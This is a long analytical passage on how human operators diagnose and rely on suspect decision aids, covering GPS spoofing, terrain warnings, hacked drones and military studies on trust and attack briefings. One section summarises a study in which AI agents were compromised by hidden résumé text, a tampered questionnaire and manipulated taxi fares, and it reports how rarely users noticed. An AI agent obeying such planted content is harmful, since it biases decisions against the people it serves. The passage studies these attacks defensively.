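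An incident in Romania shows how hard it can be to dismiss a warning safely. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air* gives preliminary data about an approach to Bacău on 2 December 2025. GPS fault messages appeared several times, and the aircraft ended up about four nautical miles to the right of its approach path, although its navigation system still indicated high accuracy. A terrain warning sounded while the crew were trying to regain the path. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked the controller for headings and landed safely. The preliminary data do not establish whether the warning was false. The GPS faults gave the crew reason to doubt it, but the aircraft was also well off course near the ground, so a real warning was quite possible.

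OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft and attributed nearly all the spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts, so the crews' distrust is a side effect. These reports show how an attack on trust could work, but they do not show that any attacker has gained from one.

### When distrust costs more than deception

In the analyst's case, distrust did more harm because she ignored the aid for a long time and all errors were equally bad. More generally, it costs more than deception when

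n × (p₁ − p₀) × h > k × s × H

On the left, n is the number of decisions she makes without the aid, p₁ and p₀ are her accuracy with and without it, and h is the harm from an ordinary error. On the right, k is the number of false outputs, s is the share she believes, and H is the harm from believing one. If the two harms are equal and she would have believed all five false outputs, distrust does more harm than the false outputs once she has ignored the aid for over 50 decisions. If each false output concerned a decision 20 times as important as usual, distrust would do more harm only after over 1,000 decisions.

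An attacker who cares about one moment, such as a ship's turn in a narrow strait, should therefore prefer deception. Causing distrust makes more sense when people use the aid all day, especially if the attacker can reach it only briefly.

How much an operator loses by distrusting a sound aid also depends on what she uses instead. In Lebiere's task, the alternative is a commander whose arrows are always right unless someone has tampered with them. By the model's starting times, giving up the aid lengthens the average search from 6.6 to 8 seconds and causes no wrong arrows. An operator who sees both figures and uses the aid only when it will be right could average 4.5 seconds (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8). The operator who uses the aid best therefore loses the most by abandoning it, 3.5 seconds per search.

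A pilot at 32,000 feet can switch off the enhanced terrain warnings with almost no risk, because there is no terrain at that height. Distrusting them during a night approach could lead to a crash. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms until crews silence the system or hesitate to obey it. If the attacker then spoofed an aircraft's position near high ground, a single ignored warning could do more harm than thousands of slower searches.

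Still, an attacker cannot count on people to give up an aid. Participants in the Klingbeil study kept following an AI after its errors had reduced their trust in it, and the effect Lu and colleagues found was small. Visible errors may also prompt an investigation that exposes the attacker. The attack is more likely to work where an organisation decides for its operators. For example, an airline that tells its crews to switch off a warning also removes it for pilots who have never heard a false one.

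Whether trust recovers depends partly on whether people keep using the aid. Manzey's students regained their trust after seeing about 20 correct diagnoses, but an operator who has switched the aid off doesn't see its successes. Lebiere and colleagues report that their simulated operators did not return to well-calibrated reliance at once, though they give no figure for how long it took.

Pilots would not always benefit from regaining trust in an aid quickly. IATA found, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, that satellite receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. OPSGROUP warns that a receiver can look normal to the crew while it still holds false data. Pilots can learn little from an uneventful flight about whether a terrain warning system is sound, because over flat ground it would be silent even if it would miss a mountain.

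## Can operators tell which kind of failure they face?

A ship's officer whose position on the chart jumps onto land has about a minute to choose a course. In that time she can compare the chart with the radar, call a nearby ship by radio and perhaps restart the receiver. Each step gives her a clue to the cause, but some clues are more useful than others, and an attacker can fake several of them.

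### Clues to the cause

| Clue | Malfunction | Environmental disturbance | Attack | Can an attacker fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Often after a repair, a knock or long wear | Begins and ends with the conditions | Often at a moment that matters | Yes, by choosing the time |
| Spread to other units | Usually one unit | Similar units in the same area | One unit or a whole area | Often, by choosing the targets |
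| Link with weather or place | Weak | Strong | Follows a transmitter's range, or absent | Yes, by waiting for bad weather |
| Response to a restart | May clear the error, at least for a while | None until conditions change | None while the false signal lasts | Yes, if the attacker controls the software |
| Agreement with independent sources | They contradict the aid | They contradict it unless the same conditions affect them | They contradict it unless the attacker controls them too | Only by corrupting every source |
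| Whether errors favour someone | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Only by giving up some of the benefit |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. A programming error can show up on the same day in every unit that runs the same software, which makes it look like a disturbance or an attack. Some spoofed receivers keep giving wrong output long after the false signal ends, so they seem broken.

Onset and weather are the easiest clues to fake, because the attacker only has to wait for the right moment. Malicious software can also stay inactive for an hour after a restart, which would lead a technician to think the restart had fixed a fault.

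Independent sources are harder to fake. An attacker who moves the ship's marker on the chart would also have to falsify the radar readings. Comparing sources doesn't help if the attacker controls every reading the operator sees, as in the Stuxnet case.

The last clue is hard to fake for a different reason. An attacker who scatters errors evenly to look like chance gains nothing from most of them. But the operator can rarely use this clue to judge a single error, and she has to know who would gain from the errors. She may also see a pattern in errors that occurred by chance.

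### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change the officer's mind. For each cause, she multiplies its chance before the clue by the probability of seeing the clue under that cause, then divides by the total for all the causes:

P(cause | clue) = P(clue | cause) × P(cause) / Σ [P(clue | each cause) × P(each cause)]

Suppose that, before any other clue, an odd position reading has a 90 percent chance of coming from a malfunction, 9 percent from an environmental disturbance and 1 percent from an attack. These numbers are invented, but their order is plausible. If nearby craft then report the same error, a malfunction becomes less likely, because separate receivers rarely break in the same way at the same moment.

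| | Malfunction | Environmental disturbance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before the clue | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Probability that nearby craft share the error | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Chance after the clue | 3% | 67% | 30% |

One radio call has almost ruled out a malfunction, which had looked nearly certain. An attack is now 30 times as likely as it was before the call, but a disturbance is still the best guess. This is because a disturbance was nine times as likely as an attack to begin with, and an attack is only four times as likely to lead to such a call. A second satellite receiver on the same ship would probably not help, whether the cause is a disturbance or an attack.

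A further clue could reverse the order of likelihood. Suppose every false position lies inside the waters of one country that claims the strait, and that this has a probability of 0.5 under an attack and 0.05 under either other cause. The chance of an attack then rises to 81 percent. This calculation assumes the two clues are independent once the cause is known, which is roughly right here but would be wrong for two clues from the same screen.

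The starting chances matter just as much. In waters where spoofing is common, the officer might start with a 10 percent chance of an attack and an 81 percent chance of a malfunction. The shared error alone would then raise the chance of an attack to 81 percent. A crew with a recent regional warning can therefore reasonably reach a different diagnosis from a crew without one, even if both see the same evidence.

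If the nearby craft report no error, the chance of an attack falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent with the original numbers. This drop assumes that attackers usually hit a whole area. If this attacker could target one ship, so that other craft would share the error only one time in ten, the call would leave the chance of an attack at about 1 percent.

### Why attacks pass for everyday glitches

Operators don't calculate like this, and the researchers Endsley and Jones, in *Disruptions, Interruptions and Information Attack* (2001), offered an account of what they do instead. Their subject is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. They based their model on earlier research and on watching people whose job was to detect attacks on information systems. Disruptions, whether hostile or innocent, can harm awareness in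 four ways:

- They can interfere with the first sorting of information, when there is too much of it, or it arrives late, badly organised or in conflict with other information. The operator misses key items and has less time left to decide.
- They can interfere with attention. An interruption draws the operator into a new task, and she loses track of the others.
- They can lower her confidence in information. Even when the information is correct, she hesitates to act on it and spends time looking for confirmation.
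- They can change how she interprets what she sees, so that she takes an abnormal situation for a normal one.

The third of these is an attack on the operator's trust in an aid that works properly. The fourth explains most directly why operators misdiagnose attacks. According to Endsley and Jones, people match what they see against situations they already know, and operators often deal with software glitches, maintenance and forgotten passwords. If the signs fit one of these, the operator may never consider an attack. After settling on an ordinary explanation, she tends to explain away whatever contradicts it.

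An attacker can make an attack look like a routine fault by adding or imitating signs of routine trouble, or by hiding the one sign that doesn't fit. For example, an intruder might make failed logins look like those of a user who has forgotten a password. Conflicting information should be a strong warning of an attack, but operators learn to discount it because sensors so often disagree for technical reasons.

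Operators often have good reason to assume a malfunction, because if 90 percent of odd readings come from malfunctions, that guess will usually be right. They go wrong when they keep assuming it after a clue that should have changed their minds, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did when a buoy they expected never appeared. Endsley and Jones called their model preliminary and did not test it in an experiment, so it is more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence of how often those things happen.

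### Noticing a compromised AI agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice an attack during ordinary work. The study had 303 participants each complete three of nine office tasks with AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web search. Some of these agents act on their own, but most of the tasks ended with advice that the participant could accept or reject. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In one, hidden text in a résumé made the agent favour that candidate. In another, a tampered questionnaire made a patient seem dangerously depressed. In a third, the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare when it compared taxi prices.

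Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing the attack. They also compared three kinds of warning. The table gives the percentage of attacks noticed, with separate figures for participants with advanced computing expertise.

| Warning | Everyone | Computing experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
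| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| An alert that interrupts the work | 25.0 | 22.2 | 26.5 |

The paper's headline figure, that only 8.6 percent of participants perceived the attacks, applies only to the group with the disclaimer. Across all three groups, the figure was 14.1 percent. These percentages also seem to count tasks rather than people, since 6.8 percent of the 69 experts in the first group is not a whole number. By another count in the paper, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, noticed an attack.

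Noticing that something was odd was much easier than diagnosing it. Li and colleagues report that 2.7 percent correctly identified the attack. That figure also seems to come from the disclaimer group, because elsewhere the paper reports 2.7 percent for the disclaimer and 17.2 percent for the interrupting alert.

The researchers call the lower scores of the computing experts an "expert's paradox", and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work but assume that it works honestly. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts in the disclaimer group noticed, compared with 8.1 percent of the others. But the overall gap in that group is small, at about 14 of 207 tasks for experts against 33 of 342 for the others, and chance could easily produce it. It is safer to conclude that computing expertise did not help. People who felt sure they could spot problems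 with AI also noticed attacks no more often than people who did not.

The interrupting alert worked best when participants could check the output at a glance. It raised detection from 6 to 40 percent for a cover letter in which the attack had put a German spelling of "university", and from 10 to 50 percent for a web search. Detection rose only from 8 to 15 percent for the taxi fares and from 9 to 15 percent for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. That is plausible, but only about 20 people did each task with this alert, so 15 percent is three people.

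People who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards. Several took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after their safety.

The comparison between warnings has two weaknesses. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the reported percentages match the table. More importantly, every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms. A participant who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score. Some of the improvement from 8.6 to 25 percent may therefore have come from participants becoming warier of everything.

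### Noticing a hacked drone

Drone operators did far better in experiments at Duke University. An attacker can spoof the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate, but the drone's camera still shows the ground beneath it. The operator can compare the camera image with the drone's reported position on the map. If the map shows a coastline where the camera shows a road junction, the reported position is false.

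In the group's first experiment, 36 people each supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They steered the drones around hazards and counted road junctions. They occasionally received notices that a particular drone might have been hacked, about half of which were false alarms. Participants correctly identified 78 percent of the real attacks and dismissed 84 percent of the false alarms after only a tutorial and a practice session. Checking for attacks did not make their junction counts less accurate.

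Participants who took longer to decide were right less often. Hesitation may do harm, but difficult cases also take longer, so this result is a poor reason to hurry operators. People with more video game experience did better. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) later modelled participants' searches and found two main strategies, neither significantly more accurate than the other.

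The drone operators caught 78 percent of attacks, compared with between 9 and 25 percent for Li's participants, because they knew that hacking was part of the exercise, a notice told them which drone to check, and they had a picture that the attacker had not altered. The simulated attacks were also crude, turning the drone at least 30 degrees off course. A slow drift in position would be much harder for an operator to notice. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out that some attacks with false data can stay hidden even from systems that compare several sensors.

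Alerts may have mattered most to how well operators responded in a study by Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*. The operators controlled an unmanned ground vehicle, and separate "sentinel" software was meant to warn them of attacks. When no alert came, they still grew suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and disagreed widely about what to do. The researchers rated 17.2 percent of these responses as less desirable and 21.9 percent as over-reliance. In "false-positive" scenarios, 95.3 percent of responses were highly desirable, so false alerts seldom led these operators into a bad decision.

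### Suspicion and manipulated information

An operator who gets no alert has only her own suspicion to prompt a check. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) summarises a US Air Force research programme that defined suspicion as the combination of uncertainty about some information, a sense that someone may mean harm, and active thought about other explanations. Unlike a distrustful person, a suspicious person has not yet made up her mind, which makes suspicion useful for diagnosis, though tiring.

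In one of the programme's experiments, 261 students chose routes for a military convoy with help from an automated aid. The researchers warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked it. The aid always recommended the best of three routes to some students, always the worst to others, and a mixture to a third group. Suspicion rose with the amount of bad advice and was highest when the aid always recommended the worst route. The researchers had expected the mixture to arouse the most suspicion, because it created the most uncertainty.

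The students had some reason for this, because an aid that picked routes at random would choose the worst one six times in a row only once in 729 attempts. A consistent run of worst choices therefore suggests intent, but a simple programming error that reversed the ranking would have the same effect. The result should worry anyone who expects operators to become suspicious of a careful attacker, who would give good advice almost every time and bad advice once.

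Students who had to do sums by hand, work within a 15-second limit or both were generally less suspicious, though the effect was small. Operators may therefore be least likely to suspect an attack when they are busiest, which is also when an attacker would prefer to strike. Suspicion also seems to fade. In preliminary results from another study in the programme, with about 370 people, it rose, levelled off and then fell during a session. A warning given at the start of a watch may therefore be much less effective some hours later.

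Suspicion can also spread between people. In a small experiment with 31 participants, suspicion grew after a group discussion, especially when the researchers had planted someone who voiced it. On a ship's bridge, one doubtful officer could prompt the others to check the radar, or lead them all to mistake a loose cable for an attack.

The convoy experiment did not test whether suspicious students were better at telling a hacked aid from a faulty one. An older Air Force study, *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* (Autrey, 2001), measured detection directly. In two 20-minute simulations, 32 people played air defence commanders who used their own radars and reports from a network to decide which aircraft to let through and which to shoot down. Autrey told them that an enemy might manipulate the information and asked them to report any discrepancy. About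 half of the aircraft had one, but participants reported only 16 percent of the discrepancies in the first simulation and 19 percent in the second.

Between the two simulations, most participants had a short lesson on looking for conflicting reports, missing or excess reports, or both. The lesson did not help, but the results don't show that it did harm either. The group taught about conflicting reports found 7.6 percent both before and after the lesson, while an untrained group found 23.2 percent in the second simulation.

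The experiment was a poor test of training. Participants answered only a little over half of the questions about the lesson correctly, so many of them had not absorbed it. The button for reporting discrepancies gave no response, and some people stopped pressing it because they thought it was broken. The running score also fell while a hostile aircraft stayed in the area, so players could identify enemies without comparing reports. The low detection rate is probably due partly to these problems and partly to the pace of the task, which left little time to compare sources.

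None of these experiments asked people to choose between a malfunction, an environmental disturbance and an attack. Most measured whether people noticed a problem, or asked them to decide whether one drone was hacked. Telling the causes apart is harder, so operators would probably do worse at it with the same information.

### What helps, and how many false alarms it brings

An independent check is the most promising aid to diagnosis because it uses the clue that attackers find hardest to fake. How often it raises false alarms depends on how much disagreement the operator tolerates. Suppose a ship's computer compares the satellite position with a radar position every minute, and that when both systems are working properly, the difference between the positions is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 50 metres.

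| Alarm sounds when positions differ by | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 150 metres | About 4 a day |
| 200 metres | About 1 every 11 days |
| 250 metres | About 1 every 3 years |

The widest setting gives few false alarms, but an attacker could move the ship almost 250 metres without triggering the alarm, which is enough to run the ship aground in a narrow channel. Large errors are also more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts, so there would be more false alarms than calculated. When two sources disagree, the officer cannot tell which is wrong without a third that shares no weakness with either, such as a compass bearing on a lighthouse.

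Displays of the aid's confidence work better against a disturbance than against an attack. A score like the one Park and colleagues tested can show that a case is unlike the training data, but an attacker may be able to falsify the confidence along with the answer. If a display marks 5 percent of ordinary cases as doubtful, it gives 50 false alarms in 1,000 such cases. If it also marks 12 of 20 unfamiliar cases, fewer than one in five of the marked cases are unfamiliar. A high score can mislead even without an attacker, as when the airliner near Bacău was four miles off its approach path while its navigation system indicated high accuracy.

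Warnings prompt people to check, but their value depends on how often they are right. About half of the notices in the drone experiment were genuine. If only 10 in 1,000 were genuine, operators with the same skill would catch about 8 of the 10 attacks and wrongly report hacking in about 158 of the other 990 cases. Fewer than one in 20 of their "hacked" verdicts would be correct, and each wrong verdict would send an unhacked drone home. Operators would probably learn to dismiss most notices, including some of the genuine ones. A warning is therefore more useful if the operator can quickly check it, as operators in the experiment could with the drone's camera.

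Training has the weakest evidence behind it as a way to improve diagnosis. More than 90 percent of the participants who noticed an attack under Li's two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but this was only a stated intention, and caution alone does not help anyone tell an attack from a fault. Autrey describes earlier work by Biros (1998) in which suspicion and experience improved the detection of manipulated data but training did not. Suspicion also made people in that work less productive.

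Training can also make people too suspicious. Courses in detecting lies have left trainees readier to call honest statements false, although telling them about this bias can reduce or remove it. When attacks are rare, a small rise in the rate of false reports can add many more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose training doubles the share of manipulated readings an operator catches from 20 to 40 percent, but raises her false reports from 2 to 6 percent of sound readings. In 1,000 readings with 10 manipulated ones, she catches two more attacks and raises about 40 more false alarms. Autrey scored only correct reports, so her study cannot show whether training increased false alarms. A fair test of any course would mix attacks with ordinary faults, bad weather and long periods in which nothing is wrong.

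Better displays might reduce the need for training by showing operators the clues directly. The ship's officer could have a panel showing the radar position, the satellite position and any reports of the same error from nearby ships, so that she would not have to spend half of her minute on the radio. A project that began in 2025, described in the University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors*, aims to design displays that help operators detect and diagnose attacks on military ground vehicles without overloading them. An attacker who can falsify the reports from nearby ships could mislead her through the panel, so she would still need at least one source independent of it, such as the view from the bridge window.

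## Does knowing the cause change how far people rely on the aid?

An experiment could test whether learning why her position jumped on the chart would change what the ship's officer does with the next reading. Every participant would see the same aid make the same errors, and only the explanation would vary. One group would hear that a saboteur had interfered, another that a part had failed, a third that a solar storm was to blame, and a fourth would hear nothing. Any difference in how often the groups followed the aid would then come from the explanation. The experimenter would also have to measure trust separately from reliance.

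Bisantz and Seong came close to this design in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids*. They compared sabotage, a hardware or software fault and an unspecified cause, but apparently had no group that was told about an environmental disturbance. Barber's theory of trust suggests that sabotage should harm trust most, because it also damages the expectation of good faith. Bisantz and Seong report only "some support" for the factors in their framework. According to Daly's summary of the finding, different causes "may impact" how far people trust and use an aid. Neither statement shows which cause does the most harm, or how much.

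### Two experiments on attacks and safeguards

Fields tested whether an attack changes what people do, as well as what they say about the aid. His first experiment used 56 crew members from AWACS aircraft, the US Air Force's flying radar stations. They directed simulated unmanned aircraft that identified approaching planes, and shot down the hostile ones. They could check an identification by sending a message to a simulated AWACS aircraft, and Fields counted these checks as less trusting behaviour.

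Five minutes into the simulation, everyone received a message that someone had tried to attack the network. Some participants then saw two false identifications, a friendly plane labelled hostile and a hostile plane labelled friendly. Fields also varied how well protected people felt by telling some that the unit defending the network was 90 percent effective and others that it was 60 percent.

He found no significant effect of either the attack or the safeguard on checking. But his estimate of the attack's effect is so imprecise that it is almost meaningless. In his regression, a coefficient of 3 would mean that the attack multiplied the odds of a person checking by about 20. The estimated coefficient was −9.5 with a standard error of 42, which gives a 95 percent range from about −92 to +73.

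An estimate this loose often means that the calculation failed because nearly everyone in some group did the same thing. The full model also classified 78 percent of participants correctly, compared with 65 percent for a model with none of the factors, although no single factor was significant at the usual 5 percent level. The attack may have changed how often people checked, perhaps in combination with what they had heard about the defenders, without the test detecting it. Fields does not report the checks separately for each group, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

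Checking was also a poor measure of trust because participants lost points for it, and some told Fields they had been too busy to check or had forgotten they could. Of those who dealt with the friendly plane labelled hostile, 20 shot it down and only three asked the AWACS aircraft first.

Fields changed the task for a second experiment with 38 Air Force officers, who defended an area with missile sites. He cut the number of aircraft from 48 to 23 and had the officers rate their confidence in each hostile identification from 1 to 5 before they fired. He also introduced two people as the network's attacker and defender. They then went to another room and did nothing further, as the attack was part of the program. Some officers saw four friendly planes labelled hostile, and an alarm alerted them whenever they shot one down.

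The attack again had no significant effect (p = 0.965). The safeguard had a weak effect. Officers who were told that the defender was 97 percent effective gave lower ratings than those who were told 57 percent. Fields had predicted the opposite, because a good safeguard should make people more willing to rely on what it protects. He suggests that the officers expected good protection and felt let down when errors appeared.

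A simpler explanation is that an alert from a very good defender is more believable than one from a poor defender. All the officers received an alert about an attempted attack, and an officer who took the better defender's alert seriously would have had reason to doubt her screen even if she never saw an error.

The effect may also be due to chance. It was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.077), Fields reports two different sizes for it, and he found nothing similar in the first experiment (p = 0.881). He also accidentally left out the question that would have shown whether the officers remembered how effective the defender was. Fields nevertheless states in the thesis's abstract that safeguards have a negative effect on trusting behaviour. He also suggests that military units might want to create doubt about their safeguards, which would be rash on this evidence.

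### Why the second experiment could have missed an effect

The scoring may have hidden any loss of confidence. Officers won more points for a correct identification, and lost more for a wrong one, when they had given a higher rating. If the gains and losses were equal, an officer who gave a rating of c and had a probability p of being right could expect a score proportional to

c × p − c × (1 − p) = c × (2p − 1)

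This is highest at a rating of 5 whenever p is above one half. An officer who thought that a third of the identifications were false should still have given a 5 every time. Most ratings were high, and Fields suspected that some officers chose their ratings to earn points. He also averaged each officer's ratings over the whole session, including the minutes before the attack, which would make any change after the attack look smaller.

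The experiment was small as well. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
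|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |

Fields tested about 19 officers with the attack and 19 without it, so he could expect to detect only a very large effect. His result is compatible with the attack lowering confidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, which would matter in practice, or raising it by as much.

Fields had no group that blamed the same errors on a malfunction, a more basic problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. He warned all his participants about information attacks, and all of them received the message that one had been attempted. Nearly all the officers in the second experiment later said they had believed that real people were attacking and defending the network. The groups without false identifications therefore also thought they were under attack, so Fields was comparing people who saw errors during a supposed attack with people who saw none.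 He recommended that future research compare attacks with malfunctions, including whether trust falls further and takes longer to recover when the failure is intentional.

### An announced attack under light and heavy workloads

A year later, at the same Air Force school, Daly found a very large effect with a sample of almost the same size. His 40 participants, mostly graduate students in the Air Force, played weapons directors, who work aboard an AWACS aircraft and send fighters against enemy planes. A software agent recommended which aircraft to send where, and participants could accept its recommendations one at a time or all at once from a menu. Directing each aircraft by hand took at least three clicks, while the menu could direct ten almost instantly.

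After training, half of the participants read that all systems were working. The other half read that an information attack had hit the system and seemed to target the agent's recommendations, which tests showed had become about 15 percent less effective and reliable. Daly also varied the workload by giving some participants about two and a half times as many aircraft to manage. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after the main session, and the share of the agent's recommendations that participants accepted.

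| Workload and briefing | Trust before | Trust after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, all systems working | 4.99 | 4.72 | 82% |
| Light, attack | 5.29 | 3.54 | 42% |
| Heavy, all systems working | 5.00 | 4.90 | 84% |
| Heavy, attack | 4.93 | 3.38 | 62% |

The attack briefing lowered trust by a similar amount under both workloads, but it lowered reliance by 41 percentage points under the light workload and by 22 under the heavy one. Participants with the heavy workload trusted the agent no more than the others did but accepted far more of its recommendations. One person with a light workload and an attack briefing accepted none, while everyone with a heavy workload accepted at least 42 percent.

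Daly concluded that workload changes the relationship between trust and use, based on a statistically significant difference between the two attack groups. A more direct test is to compare how much the briefing lowered reliance under each workload. On his figures, the difference between those reductions falls just short of significance (p is about 0.055).

The individual results in Daly's appendix are consistent with this. When participants are compared only with others in their own group, the correlation between trust and acceptance is about 0.64 under the light workload and 0.08 under the heavy one. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.) Less busy participants seem to have acted on their trust, while busy ones seem to have accepted recommendations whether or not they trusted the agent. With only 20 people at each workload, this difference could be due to chance.

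Daly reports a correlation of 0.68 between trust and use across all 40 participants. That probably overstates how well trust predicts use, because his trust questionnaire included statements about behaviour, such as "The agent influenced my decisions", and participants filled it in just after accepting or refusing the agent's advice.

Daly suggests that a heavy workload made people lose track of the situation, including the warning that the agent might be wrong. This may be only part of the explanation, because every participant who had read the attack briefing still reported afterwards that the scenario involved information warfare. They may have remembered the warning but decided that doubtful advice was better than leaving aircraft without orders. If so, they relied on the agent because the heavy workload meant that doing without it would have worse consequences, not because they were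 careless.

The effect of the attack itself on reliance is harder to determine, because the same briefing announced a 15 percent drop in reliability. Among participants with a light workload, acceptance fell from 82 to 42 percent, whereas a reduction matching the announced drop would have left it at about 70 percent. The word "attack" might explain the rest of the decline, but people might have reacted just as strongly to a 15 percent drop blamed on a software bug. A third briefing that blamed the same drop on a bug would have separated the effect of the attack from that of the drop.

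Daly did not introduce any errors into the agent, because his computers could not manipulate the information while the simulation was running. The agent worked as well as before, but the briefing alone made people rely on it less. Daly saw a military use for this, since an enemy who merely believed that its own system was under attack might trust it less and take longer to decide. A false report of an attack could therefore make operators give up a working aid, at little risk to whoever spreads the report.

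Daly later published this work with David Biros, who had supervised both his thesis and Fields's, and Gregg Gunsch.

### Explanations that make people rely more

News of an attack lowered reliance in Daly's experiment, but other explanations can raise it. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with an automated detector's help. Participants who had seen the detector make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err, which was that it looked for human shapes and could be fooled by something like the shading from a tree. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

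Besides giving a different cause from Daly's briefing, this explanation describes a permanent and harmless weakness and suggests when to expect a mistake. An operator who sees a dark patch under a tree can look again at that picture and accept the detector's answer elsewhere. Someone who hears only that an enemy has interfered with the recommendations can't tell the bad ones from the good, so she has to doubt them all. The two results are therefore compatible, and both can be explained by what people learned about whether the next recommendation would be right.

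An explanation can also make people more forgiving, whether or not it helps them predict errors. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues on robots that behaved unexpectedly. Trust fell, but less when the robot explained its decisions. This finding is about trust, and people who trust a robot more may not follow it more often.

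An organisation can repair trust in an aid by blaming an outside cause. After the Minab strike, for example, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. If customers accept this, they have less reason to think badly of the software, but an operator still needs to know whether the next target is correct. She should go back to relying on the aid as before only if the outside cause has gone away or she can tell which outputs it affects.

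A related experiment by Mishler and Chen compared types of failure in a driving simulator. According to Halvachi and colleagues, 122 people drove an automated car that either worked throughout, prompted them to take over or malfunctioned. Trust fell significantly after errors in both the takeover and malfunction groups, so people can lose trust in a system even if it signals that it cannot handle a situation. Although an automated car is not a decision aid, its driver also has to decide when to stop relying on it. Mishler and Chen varied how the car failed, however, not the reason people were given for the same failure.

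People do not always fear an attack most. In a study by Ziefle and colleagues (also summarised by Halvachi and colleagues), people rating their fears about medical technology in the home worried more that a malfunction, such as a sensor error, would alter or delete their data than that someone would gain illegal access. However, they may have thought of illegal access mainly as a loss of privacy, and might have been much more afraid of an intruder who changed their readings. The study also measured what people feared in advance, which is weak evidence of what they would do once something had gone wrong.

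### Why the findings disagree

Fields's experiments do not show that operators ignore why an aid fails, since all the participants had the same cause in mind. Ignoring the cause would be reasonable in one respect, because a wrong identification can lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft whether a bug or an enemy caused the error. But the cause also affects which identifications are likely to be wrong next, as with the false entry in the threat database.

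Weak manipulations explain more of the disagreement, although the officers in Fields's second experiment did not doubt the attack. Fields warned them that someone had tried to attack the network, without saying whether the attempt had succeeded or what it had affected. Daly's briefing identified the agent's recommendations as the target and quantified the damage. Its effect on both trust and acceptance was about two standard deviations, more than twice the smallest effect either experiment could detect with about 20 people per group. A warning seems to change behaviour when it specifies which output to doubt.

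Other evidence also suggests that people respond to specific information. In both of Fields's experiments, trust in computers in general did not predict behaviour. Trust in computers for military command work was a somewhat better predictor, but narrowly missed statistical significance both times (p = 0.069 and p = 0.076). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies of AI assistance also found that a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance. General warnings about hacking may therefore change an operator's behaviour less than brief information about the aid she is using.

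Workload probably explains some of the results too. It could be why participants in Fields's first experiment rarely checked identifications, and why Daly's busy participants kept accepting advice they distrusted. It is a less convincing explanation for Fields's second experiment, which had far fewer aircraft and still showed no effect of the attack. Daly's briefing also reduced acceptance from 84 to 62 percent despite the heavy workload.

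The most likely explanation is that people adjust their reliance when the stated cause changes what they expect from the next output and they have time to act on their doubts. No result described here contradicts this, but none tests it directly. If it is right, people would respond similarly to an attack and a malfunction that made the same kind of error equally likely. They would rely less on an aid under attack if they realised that the attacker could choose the worst moment.

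Recent experiments with AI have not settled the question. Fan and colleagues found in 2025 that little attention had gone to how attacks could exploit the way people think and behave when they make decisions with AI. The experiments by Lu's and Li's teams tested people with AI systems under attack, but neither included a group that saw the same errors and blamed them on a malfunction. The comparison would be easy to run with Lu's bird pictures. Researchers could show everyone the same five wrong answers, tell each group a different cause (a hacker, a software bug or poor lighting), and count how often people followed the AI on the next ten pictures. They would need about 63 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups.

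A supervisor who warns busy staff about an attack should not assume that the staff's reliance on the aid will fall as far as their trust in it. Daly suggested bringing in extra people when an aid is in doubt, so that each has less to do. That would give operators time to check a recommendation or do the task by hand.

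## When should an operator keep relying on a suspect aid?

Doing the task by hand makes sense only if the operator will do it better than the suspect aid. She should keep relying on the aid wherever its expected loss is lower than that of the best alternative, which may be her own judgement, another instrument or a colleague. To find the expected loss of an option, multiply the chance of an error in each case by what that error would cost, then add up the results:

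L = Σ eᵢ × cᵢ

Here eᵢ is the chance of an error in case i and cᵢ is how serious that error would be. Evidence of a fault isn't enough to decide whether to keep relying on the aid, because the alternative makes errors too.

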